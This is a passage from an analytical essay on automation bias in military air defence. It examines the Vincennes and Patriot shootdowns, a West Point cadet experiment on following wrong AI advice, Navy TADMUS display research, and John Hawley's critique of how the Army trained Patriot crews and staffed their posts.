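The F-14 identification falls between a human error and a machine error. It began as one operator's reading of an IFF reply and then appeared as text beside a symbol on the large displays that the captain and his senior officers used.

On these displays, an operator could attach a typed label of up to 24 characters to any track, according to the U.S. Department of Defense report. The position and speed of the track's computer-generated symbol came from the radar, but the label could be a crew member's guess. Someone looking only at the screen might reasonably have trusted the label "F-14" as much as the position, which fits Crist's view that entering the identification made it authoritative.

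If the label counts as machine output, the Vincennes case comes much closer to passing the test, because the label was wrong and the ship's automatic queries were returning only a civilian code. Whether it should count depends on whether the crew believed the computer had identified the aircraft. People who believe that may defer to the label as they would to a real machine classification. But the crew had heard a colleague announce the F-14 over the internal circuit, and the testimony in the report does not suggest that they thought the identification came from the computer.

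The label may also have had little effect on Rogers. Crist wrote that Rogers's large display stayed on the small boats throughout, and that Rogers relied on his adviser's spoken assessments of the aircraft. The label is more likely to have influenced others in the room, though its effect on them is hard to separate from that of the announcement.

The third condition also remains doubtful, because Crowe argued that the crew would have treated the aircraft as hostile even without the label. He thought Rogers could neither control nor discount certain problems, such as the unanswered warnings and the shortage of time, and none of these was a computer error.

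The F-14 label shows how people can come to trust a human guess as if the system had produced it. It is weaker evidence that this is why the Vincennes fired.

### What experiments have found

Nobody can rerun a real shootdown decision without the computer's advice. An experiment can come close by asking people for an answer, giving them advice and letting them answer again. Kahn and colleagues (2026) did this with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians.

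The civilians came from an earlier survey experiment, which Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published in 2024. It covered 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, Russia and China. For the comparison with cadets, the researchers kept only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or enemy from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds and some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, they answered, received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, chosen at random, and could then change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. In the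 remaining rounds, participants received no advice.

The researchers measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, in which people could check the aircraft for themselves. The design of these rounds meets all three conditions of the test: the advice is wrong, better evidence is on the screen, and the first answer shows what the person would have done without the advice.

| Result in the easier rounds with AI advice | Civilians | Cadets |
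|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, share of trials with wrong advice, adjusted for individual differences | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch on correct AI advice, share of all trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to make an error by following the AI. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. They suggest that military education and AI training may explain it, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this. One of their results counts against AI training as an explanation, because people with more AI background were no less likely to make the error once the other factors were held constant. The adjustment also did not cover every difference between the groups. For example, the civilians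 took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets earned a small course bonus for taking it.

Even the civilians' errors are not all clear cases of bias. In the practice rounds they were right only 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, against 77 per cent for the cadets. They therefore had good reason to follow an adviser described as extensively tested.

Whether the adviser was a machine also made little difference. Cadets changed their answers 6.5 per cent of the time on AI advice and 6.1 per cent on human advice, while civilians did so 12.1 and 11.1 per cent of the time. Neither difference was statistically significant. The adviser's testing did influence the cadets, who switched almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing. Much of what looks like automation bias here may just be deference to advice, which would also make the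 Vincennes case less unusual, since Rogers deferred to a person.

#### Algorithm aversion

Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of trials in both groups, far more often than automation bias, but this figure is probably much too high. If aversion were that common, efforts to make crews more sceptical could do more harm than good.

The researchers counted people as averse to algorithms if they did not switch to match correct advice. The trial totals suggest that this included people whose first answer already matched it. With 702 civilians, five easier rounds each and AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, there should have been around 1,580 trials, and the reported total was 1,592. If the researchers had kept only the trials in which the AI disagreed with the participant, the total should have been far smaller. So a cadet who recognised an enemy aircraft, heard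 the AI agree and kept the answer seems to have been counted as averse.

The same counting method makes the bias rates too low, because a person whose first answer was wrong could not switch to the wrong answer. The comparison of bias between cadets and civilians is still informative, but the experiment does not show that people distrust correct advice more often than they trust wrong advice. According to the paper, its measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

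#### Accuracy, experience and vigilance

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, whose work the paper cites, described automation bias as using an aid as a shortcut in place of careful searching and thinking. If that is right, a reliable aid should cause more bias than an erratic one, because people have less reason to keep checking it. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, did find that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

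The Patriot record fits this finding only loosely. Success in 1991 encouraged trust, and the crews who saw many false tracks in 2003 became warier. But the same crews had seen false tracks before they shot down White.

In the nine-country survey, Horowitz and Kahn found that automation bias does not fall steadily as knowledge of AI increases. The pattern resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered the AI knowledge questions correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

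#### Cadets and combat crews

The cadets are a better stand-in for an air-defence crew than the general public, but they are students identifying pictures. They are not under fire and lose nothing by waiting. The researchers call for further experiments with non-commissioned officers and more experienced officers. Such experiments would be relevant to the Vincennes, where petty officers made the false reports and the man who accepted them had served on the ship for five years.

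The cadets also committed to an answer before they heard the advice, which probably made them more independent. A Patriot crew had to form a view of the track with the missile symbol already on the screen. The advice in the experiment was wrong about half the time, much more often than an air-defence crew would expect from its equipment.

Finally, the participants worked alone, so the study could not reproduce a second battery's confirmation or a shouted report across a control room. It also could not measure omission errors, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The experiment supports the view that trained people can follow wrong automated advice even when visible evidence contradicts it, but its 8.3 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often a Patriot or Aegis crew would do so.

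### The limits of the case evidence

Four shootdowns in 36 years are too few to support general claims about how crews behave, especially since they involve two systems, several generations of software and different kinds of error. They are also a biased sample. Investigators studied these crews because their decisions ended badly, and had no reason to look as closely at crews who relied on the same equipment and were right.

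Heavy reliance on automation may be just as common in successful engagements. The Patriot crews of 2003 probably trusted the computer about as much in their nine engagements with real missiles as in the two with friendly aircraft. A crew's reliance on the computer before a mistaken shootdown is therefore weak evidence that reliance makes such shootdowns more likely. Testing that would require comparing error rates when crews accepted the computer's label with error rates when they questioned it. The errors in the second group would have to include any real missiles that sceptical crews let through, because otherwise the comparison would miss the harm scepticism can do.

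Hindsight affects the second condition most. An investigator who knows that the airliner was climbing will look for the altitude first, and it then seems obvious that the crew should have too. Crist thought that a quick look at the console would have immediately exposed the error. Crowe, who had the same report, wrote that a captain and his senior officers cannot double-check every piece of data in the heat of battle. They agreed about what was on the screen, but data from the ship's tapes cannot settle their disagreement about whether it was available in practice.

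Other theories fit the cases about as well. *Machine Failing* uses the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns to argue that military accidents often begin with software development decisions made decades earlier, with too little input from the system's users. Its other two cases are the USS McCain's collision with an oil tanker in 2017 and software upgrades during the 2021 airlift from Kabul. This explanation is compatible with automation bias, since badly designed software could encourage crews to trust it too much. But there are too few accidents to tell how much each factor contributed.

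Logs from ordinary operations and exercises would be better evidence if they recorded each classification the computer made, whether the crew checked it, what the crew did, and what the object turned out to be.

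## Interface design and how it was decided

On the Vincennes, nobody could see at a glance whether an aircraft was climbing. The captain and his senior officers worked from four 42-inch-square screens, which showed tracks on a flat map with their course and speed. According to the U.S. Department of Defense investigation, these screens could not show altitude in real time. To find it, an operator had to select the track at his own console and check a small read-out, where altitude was one of eleven items. The radar controller's console did not show altitude at all, though the controller remembered hearing that the airliner had lost height.

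The read-out showed the current altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding quotes Eric Lerner, who wrote in *Aerospace America* in 1989 that controllers had to compare readings from different times and do the calculation in their heads, on scratch pads or on a calculator.

### Working out a climb from two readings

The ship's recorded data illustrate this. An operator might check the read-out when the airliner is 16 nautical miles away, turn to a radio call, and check again at 12 miles.

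| Reading | First look | Second look | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range (nautical miles) | 16 | 12 | Down 4 |
| Altitude (feet) | 11,230 | 12,370 | Up 1,140 |

To find the trend, the operator has to remember a five-digit altitude through the radio call and subtract it from the new one. The airliner, flying at about 380 knots, covered those four miles in about 38 seconds while climbing at roughly 1,800 feet a minute. But if the operator remembers only "16" from the first range, he can compare it only with the new range, 12, which is lower. The new altitude also begins with 12. The display therefore made it easy to confuse range with altitude, though this doesn't prove that the coordinator who falsely reported a descent did so.

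The example also weakens Crist's criticism that the captain's air-threat adviser could have seen the climb at a glance. A single look would have shown him an altitude of about 12,000 feet, but to see that it was increasing, he had to remember an earlier reading or watch the number for a few seconds. One look would still have helped him check a much lower altitude if somebody had given him one.

The climb was hard to see, but the officer who called out that the aircraft might be commercial had noticed it slowly rising.

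### Crowe's recommendations

Admiral Crowe wrote that Aegis had performed as designed, but he wanted changes to its displays. He recommended that the Navy examine a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. He also asked for more "human engineering" after he and the Secretary of Defense watched a partial reconstruction of the shootdown on an Aegis mock-up. To their inexperienced eyes, he wrote, the captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest. He thought the vital data should be on the large screens so that the captain and his main assistants did not have to look back and forth between displays.

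Rogers did not normally use his console read-out, so an arrow indicator there would have helped him little. He might have missed it even on the large screens, since his own display was showing the gunboats. It would have been more useful to the air-threat adviser, whose job was to watch the aircraft.

### What a Patriot symbol left out

Patriot's screen, by contrast, gave operators the computer's conclusion, and they had to take an extra step to find the data behind it. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of MIT student slides based on a public Army manual and press reports, is one of the few public descriptions of the console. It lists the display colors as green for friendly, amber for unknown and red for hostile. An operator could ask for the flight history of an unknown track, and an ellipse marked where a missile was expected to land. The ellipse could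 show uncertainty about the point of impact, but not about whether the track was a missile.

Neither these slides nor the public accounts of the shootdowns describe an on-screen indication of how well a track fitted its classification or which criteria it had met. All of them are short, so the omission is only weak evidence that the screen had none. If it had none, a track that barely met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile would have looked the same as one that met them easily.

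A list of the criteria behind the classification would have been more useful than a percentage to the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The list would have included the missing IFF reply, which would have reminded the crew that another unanswered query gave them very little new information. However, the list would have taken time to read, and they had only about a minute.

A confidence score would probably have done less for the crews who shot down the F/A-18. If radar interference creates a ghost track that moves like a ballistic missile, the track may fit the computer's criteria very well, and a score calculated from the same false data would be high. To warn the crew, the display would have needed information from outside the track, such as the number of false missile tracks that day or the presence of another Patriot radar nearby.

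Bertuccelli also criticised the console's cluttered map, which showed defended areas, weapon control areas, terrain that blocked the radar and predicted intercept points along with the tracks. He suggested borrowing ideas from air traffic control displays, but warned that a redesign or retrofit would be expensive.

The Defense Science Board had also criticised the displays for being better suited to heavy missile attacks. According to Ding, the military upgraded the software and adjusted the interface after the shootdowns. He gives no details, so it is unclear whether operators can now see why the computer has classified a track as a missile.

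### TADMUS: testing a better display

The Navy's main research response to the Vincennes shootdown was the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme, which the Office of Naval Research sponsored. Crist had made a similar proposal in August 1988, to test how stress affected the people who ran the command systems of modern warships.

The programme's researchers began by studying how officers made decisions. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, cite an analysis of how captains and tactical action officers assessed a situation. The officers were matching what they saw to something familiar in 87 per cent of the exchanges of information, and constructing a new explanation in only 12 per cent. Matching is fast and usually works, but it favours the first pattern that seems to fit.

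In simulator tests with existing displays, experienced officers made several of the mistakes that investigators had suspected on the Vincennes. They mixed up track numbers (recalling 7003 as 7033, for example) and confused ascending tracks with descending ones, and some kept their first assessment of a threat whatever they learned later. Morrison and colleagues do not report how often these errors occurred. Even so, this is the best evidence that the false report of a descent was a predictable error with such displays, which other crews could also have made.

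The researchers then designed a prototype that used data already in the ship's system. They deliberately left most of the decision-making to the officers and replaced numbers with pictures where they could. The table shows the parts of the prototype most relevant to the shootdowns.

| Part of the display | What it showed | What officers no longer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Track summary | Speed, altitude and IFF data, with an arrow for climbing, level or descending | Work out the trend from two readings |
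| Track profile | The track's past altitude and range as a line, with the reach of each side's weapons | Remember what the aircraft had done |
| Response manager | Planned actions, when to take them and which were complete | Remember which warnings they had given |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against the threat assessment, with the assumptions behind it | Search for data that contradicted it |

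The basis for assessment, which let officers see the data behind the system's judgment, came closest to what the Patriot console appears to have lacked. The altitude arrow was what Crowe had asked for, though it appeared on a console. Morrison and colleagues called it unique to their prototype and wrote that officers using conventional systems still had to infer the trend. So eight years after the shootdown, the Navy does not seem to have made such an indicator standard.

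#### The experiment with eight teams

Eight expert teams, each built around a captain and a tactical action officer, tested an earlier version of the prototype in a simulator. Each team played two scenarios with its current displays alone and two with the prototype added, and the researchers varied the order. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous tracks and little time.

With the prototype, teams identified significantly more of the tracks that independent experts considered critical, early and midway through a scenario. Late in the scenario there was no difference, perhaps because the threats had become obvious. Teams were also significantly more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats, but they warned or illuminated about as many tracks as before.

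They also talked less, with significantly fewer requests for and reports of sensor data. According to the paper's abstract, messages to clarify the tactical situation also fell significantly, but the results section reports no difference in their overall rate. A smaller share of those messages was about speed and altitude. The officers rated the prototype's usefulness at an average of 5.97 out of 7.

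Morrison and colleagues do not report how often teams fired at neutral or friendly aircraft, which is the main gap for anyone concerned with the Vincennes. A crew that can defend itself faster against real threats could also fire sooner at an airliner it has wrongly identified. Officers rated the basis for assessment highly as a way of avoiding such mistakes, but that is their opinion, not a measured effect. The researchers also lacked the resources to test each part of the display separately, so the experiment cannot show how much an altitude arrow helps.

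#### Training the teams

The other half of TADMUS was training. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe the TADMUS Integrated Trainer, one of its products, as an interactive course that sailors could take at their own pace aboard ship. It taught facts and procedures for making tactical decisions. Budget cuts, smaller crews and more overseas operations had increased the need for training at sea.

A new display may help only a team that has learned to use it. After the programme's first seven years, Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, set out plans to test the display and training together. The eight-team experiment had tested only the display, with officers who were already experts.

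### The request for an altitude indicator

Matt Jaffe, an engineer, asked for an altitude-trend indicator on Aegis more than a decade before the shootdown, according to Ding. Jaffe worked in the mid-1970s for RCA, the main Aegis contractor. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of the system, and was one of the few people on the software project who had used anything like it in combat. He told Ding that he argued for the indicator until he was screaming at his boss, and that he dared his boss to fire him.

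RCA's managers had reasons to refuse, and Jaffe accepted that some were valid. The display had little space, and more symbols could overload the operator. The radar's beam was wide vertically, which could reduce the accuracy of calculations of how fast altitude was changing. His supervisor also said that the Navy had never asked for the indicator.

A simple arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending could have misled the crew of the USS Vincennes in 1988. Just before impact, the ship's radar and the airliner's transponder gave altitudes about 600 feet apart, roughly what the airliner gained in 20 seconds. The ship's system had also switched from one source to the other during the flight, and such a switch could have made the arrow show a false climb or descent. Operators might have trusted an arrow more than a number. Engineers could have reduced the problem by averaging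 several readings from a single source, though this would have delayed the indication somewhat.

Ding uses Jaffe's story to support a wider argument about how the military buys software. For decades, the military mostly followed a "waterfall" sequence, in which officials settle the requirements first, and contractors then design, build, test and deliver the system. Operators usually try it only near the end. Jaffe recalled that RCA sent the Navy a requirements document for Aegis, and the Navy's representatives came back for one meeting of a few hours.

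Ding thinks this sequence makes accidents more likely in three ways:

1. It produces displays and controls that are hard to use under pressure. Hawley told him that an insect could have changed the settings on one early Patriot interface. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.
2. Developers do not learn how operators will really use the system. In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, because its computer lost precision after running for a long time. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a fix, but did not expect crews to go so long without restarting.
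3. By the time testers find a fault, correcting the design costs too much. Patriot's tendency to misclassify aircraft as anti-radiation missiles had appeared in tests, and it was still there in 2003.

Jaffe's story only partly fits this argument. His objection failed because neither his managers nor the Navy gave enough weight to his combat experience, not because he raised it too late. The design was not yet final when he spoke up. He complained that the Navy's input came from senior officers who had never operated such systems, so more meetings with the same officers might not have helped.

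The story also rests largely on recollection. Ding interviewed Jaffe in March 2023, almost half a century after the argument, and cites no document from the time that records the request. By then Jaffe knew how the missing indicator had come to matter, which may have sharpened his memory of it. But Lerner, in 1989, and Crowe both give independent evidence that the indicator was missing, so the uncertainty is about why RCA left it out. Crowe recommended adding one, which he would not have done if it already existed.

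Better evidence about the development process comes from the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. Its staff conducted their interviews about Aegis testing between September 1987 and March 1988, before the Vincennes shootdown, so hindsight could not have influenced them. They found that RCA's test site was on land and could not fire missiles, and that the system tested there differed from the one on ships. In tests at sea, crews could often guess the direction, timing and type of an attack. These findings support Ding's view that testing was unrealistic, but they do not show that better tests would have led the Navy to add an altitude arrow.

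### Normal accidents and high reliability

Ding compares his argument with two older theories. The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accidents theory holds that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Tight coupling means that one event quickly leads to the next, with little time to intervene. Supporters of the more optimistic theory of high reliability organizations argue that some organizations run dangerous technology safely for years by deferring to experienced operators, learning from failures and letting people on the spot take charge when necessary.

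Normal accidents theory fits the F/A-18 shootdown best, as Ding accepts. The ghost tracks probably came from an interaction between radars that each worked properly on its own, and there was very little time to stop the launch. The theory fits the Tornado shootdown less well because the Army had already seen the fault in tests.

For the Vincennes, the interface explanation depends mostly on the disputed claim that a reassigned track number misled the crew. Dotterway, who supports that claim, blamed both a poor interface and complex procedures. Ding adds that designers should have foreseen the danger and made the system alert operators when a track number changed. This is sensible advice, but it does little to explain the shootdown while the track-number claim remains doubtful.

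High reliability theory explains more of the Vincennes shootdown than Ding allows. He cites a Newsweek investigation in which a fellow officer claimed that one of the ship's tactical officers was uncomfortable with computers and stuck notes on his screen. Adding an arrow to the screen would not help such an officer, nor would it help the air-threat adviser, who trusted his colleagues' reports and did not check the data.

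Ding looks for strong evidence for his argument in a known fault that came from the development process, did not make the system more complex, and could not have been solved by more training. The Tornado case does not fully meet the last condition, because the Army could have warned crews that Patriot sometimes mistook aircraft for missiles but did not. High reliability theorists could also explain the case, since they would expect an organisation that learns poorly to fail to act on test results. The missing altitude indicator is a better example, because training can teach an operator to take two readings but cannot give him more time or a better memory.

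Ding also doubts that more experienced Patriot operators could have reduced the risk much, since they had little time and information. That is plausible for the Tornado. In the F/A-18 case, however, Alpha Battery had the same type of equipment, looked at its data, and held fire.

Another difficulty is that the same waterfall process produced the systems used in Patriot's nine engagements of real missiles and in every Aegis patrol that ended without a mistaken shootdown. The process can help explain why operators had poor displays, but not why a particular crew fired on a particular day. To explain that, Ding still needs the circumstances that the other two theories emphasise.

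Ding uses the 2021 evacuation of Kabul to show that a different process gives better results. Kessel Run, the Air Force's own software unit, had built the airlift's planning tool in short cycles with constant feedback from users. When the number of flights overloaded the tool, the team made several fixes within 12 hours. The case shows that close contact with users can speed up repairs. But the tool scheduled flights for an operation that lasted 17 days, and a failure was much less likely to kill anyone than a failure of Patriot or Aegis. Ding acknowledges these limits and says that continuous updates without fixed requirements may not be the best approach for systems such as nuclear command and control.

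## Training, staffing and the habit of trusting the system

Ding traces the 2003 shootdowns to the way the military buys software. The Army's psychologists also blamed decisions from years before the war, but they gave more weight to training and staffing. Their study began in 2004, when Major General Michael Vane emailed to ask how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Vane commanded Fort Bliss in Texas, then the home of the Army's air-defence school. The Army Research Laboratory set up the Patriot Vigilance project to answer him, and John Hawley's team gave him its first findings that October.

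### How the habit formed

The project's causal model, which Hawley published in his 2007 review, starts with "undisciplined automation", meaning automating tasks without regard to the effect on the people who remain. Patriot's operators were left with the tasks the computer could not handle. The designers and testers paid little attention to what these tasks were, whether a person could do them, how to train someone for them, or how reliable the computer and crew would be together. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the computer's known weakness at classifying tracks, but nobody tested this assumption.

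Software upgrades did not fully fix Patriot's tendency to mistake aircraft for missiles, and warnings about it did not reach training courses or the units' written procedures. Developers kept looking for technical fixes, including more artificial intelligence. A warning might have helped. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) cites research by Wickens, Dixon and Ambinder which found that people can manage imperfect automation if they know in advance what its faults are and where they come from. The crew that shot down the Tornado needed to know that a descending aircraft with a silent transponder could look like an anti-radiation missile, not just that computers make mistakes.

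Patriot's apparent success against Iraq's Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War then reassured the Army, although Postol and others disputed that success. Drawing on classified inquiry reports, Hawley describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Users continued to believe that Patriot would not mistake an aircraft for a missile. In his 2017 essay, Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses in 1991, when the automatic mode got tracks wrong. He adds that the Army cut its crews' training and experience level after the war.

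The remaining training was largely rote drills. Instructors taught crews to fight an air battle much as they taught them to set up the equipment. Setting up a radar follows a fixed order, but in an air battle the next step depends on what the crew learned from the last one. Hawley and colleagues warned that a trainee could pass every individual task and still be "clueless" about the battle as a whole. The Army's board of inquiry judged Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

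The Army tended to put inexperienced people in the key posts, both in the van from which a battery fires and in the battalion centre that directs it. As a result, the people best placed to question the system's label for a target often lacked the experience to do so. Hawley does not say how long the crews in the two shootdowns had served, so this finding is about the force as a whole.

The evidence for these links varies in strength. Operational tests had exposed the misclassification, and an official board criticised the drills, but the account of the Army's confidence after 1991 depends more on Hawley's long experience of the air-defence branch. Not every crew had the habit of trusting the system. Alpha Battery's crew, who came from the same force and culture, refused to fire on the second F/A-18.

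### Why Hawley looks past the operators

Hawley calls the result automation bias because the crews trusted the computer more than its record justified. But he warns against blaming them too much, since the Army had taught and rewarded that trust. Replacing the crews with others from the same courses would have changed little. He traces the problem to the people who conceived the system, wrote its software and procedures, trained its crews and commanded them.

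Patriot moved from manual to supervisory control through a series of upgrades over 25 years, so the people involved never had to make one big decision to give a computer control of the battle. Training and staffing changed little during that time.

The Army's human-factors specialists missed the problem too. After an Army official asked how this could have happened, Hawley's team went back through some 20 years of the specialists' Patriot reviews. The reviewers had checked controls and display symbols and given questionnaires to expert users, and their methods hardly changed as the system did. They had not discussed whether operators could still supervise it effectively. When tests exposed human errors, officials often called them training problems to fix later, but most went unfixed. The reviews did not mention the Vincennes, although specialists elsewhere had discussed the case widely.

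In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army about the dangers of automation in air defence and arguing for caution with Patriot's automatic mode, but he "got nowhere". By Hawley's own account, a senior warrant officer on the 2003 investigation later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened" to Patriot in Iraq. He also concedes that his field is good at predicting what kinds of error will occur but very weak at predicting when or how many, so the Army could not have known in 1992 how likely these failures were.

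### Why supervising can take more skill than operating

An operator who identifies a track by hand learns about it along the way, while a supervisor starts with the computer's conclusion and has to work out whether it is wrong. To do that, he needs to understand both the air battle and how the computer classifies tracks. To doubt the label on the Tornado, for example, an operator would have had to know how broad the missile criteria were, and that the missing IFF reply was already one of them.

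Hawley and colleagues describe a Catch-22 of supervisory control. Designers automate a task because they think a computer can do it better than a person, then keep a person to overrule the computer when it is wrong.

Automation also makes the necessary skill harder to acquire. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that beginners often learn poorly on automated equipment. On a manual system, they can start with simple situations and move on to harder ones, but a system that runs itself may give them nothing to do. Gary Klein, who studies expert decisions, adds that software that filters information can hide the patterns beginners need to see. Hawley and colleagues therefore ask whether Patriot operators should first learn on a less automated system, but leave the question for research.

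Reliable automation strengthens the habit of trusting the system, because the crew seldom sees it fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a computer mislabels one track in 10,000 and a trainee watches 100 tracks a shift. In four months of five-day weeks he would see about 8,700 tracks, with roughly a 42 per cent chance that none was mislabelled. If the computer were ten times as reliable, that chance would rise to about 92 per cent. More operators would then see their first mislabelled track in combat, even though the computer made fewer mistakes overall.

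This argument fits the Tornado shootdown better than the F/A-18 shootdown. Crews in Kuwait saw so many ghost tracks that they had plenty of practice doubting them, but they probably saw real aircraft labelled as missiles much less often.

Simulators can supply the missing failures, but only those that somebody has thought of. Hawley and colleagues estimate that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because people recognise it and tailor their responses to it. A course that replays the 2003 shootdowns could therefore teach crews to spot those two errors but leave them unprepared for a different one.

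#### How long crews trained

The team compared American Patriot crews with Israeli Patriot crews and with American air traffic controllers who handle aircraft between airports. The figures for the American Patriot crews are estimates from experts on the system.

| Job | Time to qualify | Route |
|---|---|---|
| US Patriot control officer | About 8 months | Four months of Patriot training, then as little as four in a unit |
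| US Patriot control assistant (enlisted) | About 9 months | 19-week course, more than half on maintenance, then as little as four months in a unit |
| Israeli Patriot control officer | At least 31 months | Courses alternating with service in a unit |
| US air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months | Four months at an academy, then two to three years as an apprentice |

Hawley and colleagues also cite a rule of thumb that a complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work. American crews fell well short of that. But the Israeli total includes time that future officers spend in the enlisted ranks, so it overstates the difference in training for the same job. Hawley's team gives no error rates for any of these groups and does not claim that the longer programmes are the right length.

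Israel's testing of its crews may matter as much as the extra months of training. Israeli operators took regular practical exams after they qualified, and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically. An American battery could do the same without waiting for a 31-month course.

### The Army's way and the Navy's

Aegis and Patriot had very similar automatic functions, but the two services used them differently. According to Kahn and colleagues, several qualified officers and sailors on an Aegis ship help to identify each track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. The Navy's 1991 training manual warned them that equipment could fail and called their training "a never-ending process". The Army made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and two people in a van controlled a battery's engagements.

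Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Navy organised itself to favour human decisions and the Army to favour automated ones. That is broadly right, but some of the contrast comes from their different targets, since the Army came to prefer the automatic mode only after Patriot was given the role of intercepting ballistic missiles. The Navy manual appeared three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so its caution may be partly a result of that disaster, and it is poor evidence of how the Navy trained its crews in 1988.

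The Navy's approach did not protect the Iranian airliner either. The Vincennes had a roomful of people to identify aircraft, but nobody effectively checked their reports before they reached the captain. The air-warfare coordinator should have done this, but he was new to the post, and the tactical information coordinator had taken over much of his role. That left nobody in a good position to correct the false reports that the airliner was descending.

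The captain's air-threat adviser could also have checked the reports, but he accepted them because he knew the people making them and considered them reliable. A Patriot crew might similarly trust a computer because it had worked well before. More training might have made the air-warfare coordinator competent, but the adviser needed the habit of looking at the data even when he trusted his colleagues.

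This complicates one of the remedies that Hawley and colleagues borrow from high-reliability organisations. In such organisations, they write, authority moves to whoever has the most expertise, regardless of rank. But in a crisis, a crew can easily mistake confidence for expertise. On the Vincennes, authority moved from a weak officer to a more forceful man who was wrong.

Another of their suggestions, crew resource management, would have suited the Vincennes better. Airlines use this training to teach crews to draw on all the information available from their members and instruments. The Navy's own research after the shootdown, which included TADMUS, supported a similar approach. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) reports that this research found that ships must train whole teams as well as individuals, and that better equipment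 cannot give a marginally skilled operator a sound grasp of the situation. The Navy did not always apply these lessons. In 2024 the Gettysburg's crew had trained too little with the rest of its strike group, and people aboard again failed to press their doubts.

### What the Army changed

Hawley's team made two main recommendations to Vane. The Army should rethink the operators' role so that soldiers, not the computer, decided whether to fire, and it should develop much more expert crews. The Defense Science Board separately called for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and colleagues later pointed to the Army's helicopter branch as a model, because its warrant officers remain expert pilots throughout their careers instead of moving to command and staff jobs.

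#### The first test

In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software, called Post-Deployment Build 6, that was meant to correct problems from the war. It also tried a larger fire coordination centre in the battalion command post, similar in concept to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. The Army hoped that more people with a wider view would make better decisions.

Involving more people in a decision also takes more time. Hawley writes that the decision about the Tornado had to be made in under ten seconds, while the RAF inquiry estimated about a minute. The inquiry's figure is preferable because its members reconstructed the incident, but even a minute is short for a battery to discuss a decision with its headquarters.

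The unit in the test completed its training events without reaching the required standard, and mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, or the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". Because the crews were poorly prepared, the results could not show whether the software and the new centre worked well. The Army Evaluation Center concluded that the new version required more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. Even so, the request to release the software to units mostly left out the human problems.

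Hawley found a bureaucratic reason why such findings produced no changes. When a test exposed an equipment fault, the programme manager had to produce a plan to fix it, and an independent evaluator followed the plan's progress. For training faults, the evaluator could only inform the commands responsible, which did not have to reply.

#### Hawley's verdict in 2017

In 2007 Hawley expected the Army to revise its training to emphasise supervised practice and active thinking over crew drills. Ten years later, he reported that the Army had still not implemented such approaches. The table shows his assessment of the main reforms.

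| Reform | Position in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Accept that the computer can be wrong | Done, and perhaps the most important change |
| Teach crews to question a label | Trainees practised incidents like those of 2003 and learned how to query the system |
| Add oversight of decisions to fire | Done, through changes to the chain of command |
| Lengthen training | No substantial increase |
| Replace drills with practice in judgment | Mostly additions to older courses |
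| Keep crews in post until they are proficient | Not done |

The changes that had lasted were mainly those that fitted into existing courses and procedures. Breaking Defense reported that the Army had "reformed and increased" operator training, but "increased" overstates what Hawley found. He also wrote that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

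His assessment is valuable because he had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, but he gives no figures for the errors or for the length of the courses in 2017. He was also judging an Army that had once ignored his advice. His essay is now nearly a decade old, so it doesn't show how Patriot crews train today.

Researchers were still working on the problem. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, a report published after March 2015, presents a desktop course to improve judgment and problem-solving among less experienced launch crews. Its developers tested and validated the course, but the Army may not have made it a regular part of training.

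By 2017 Hawley had also become less sure that training could solve the problem. He still thought a system with a poorly trained crew was in effect fully automatic, but he no longer knew what "adequately trained" meant. People are very bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment, and he suspected it was unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably.

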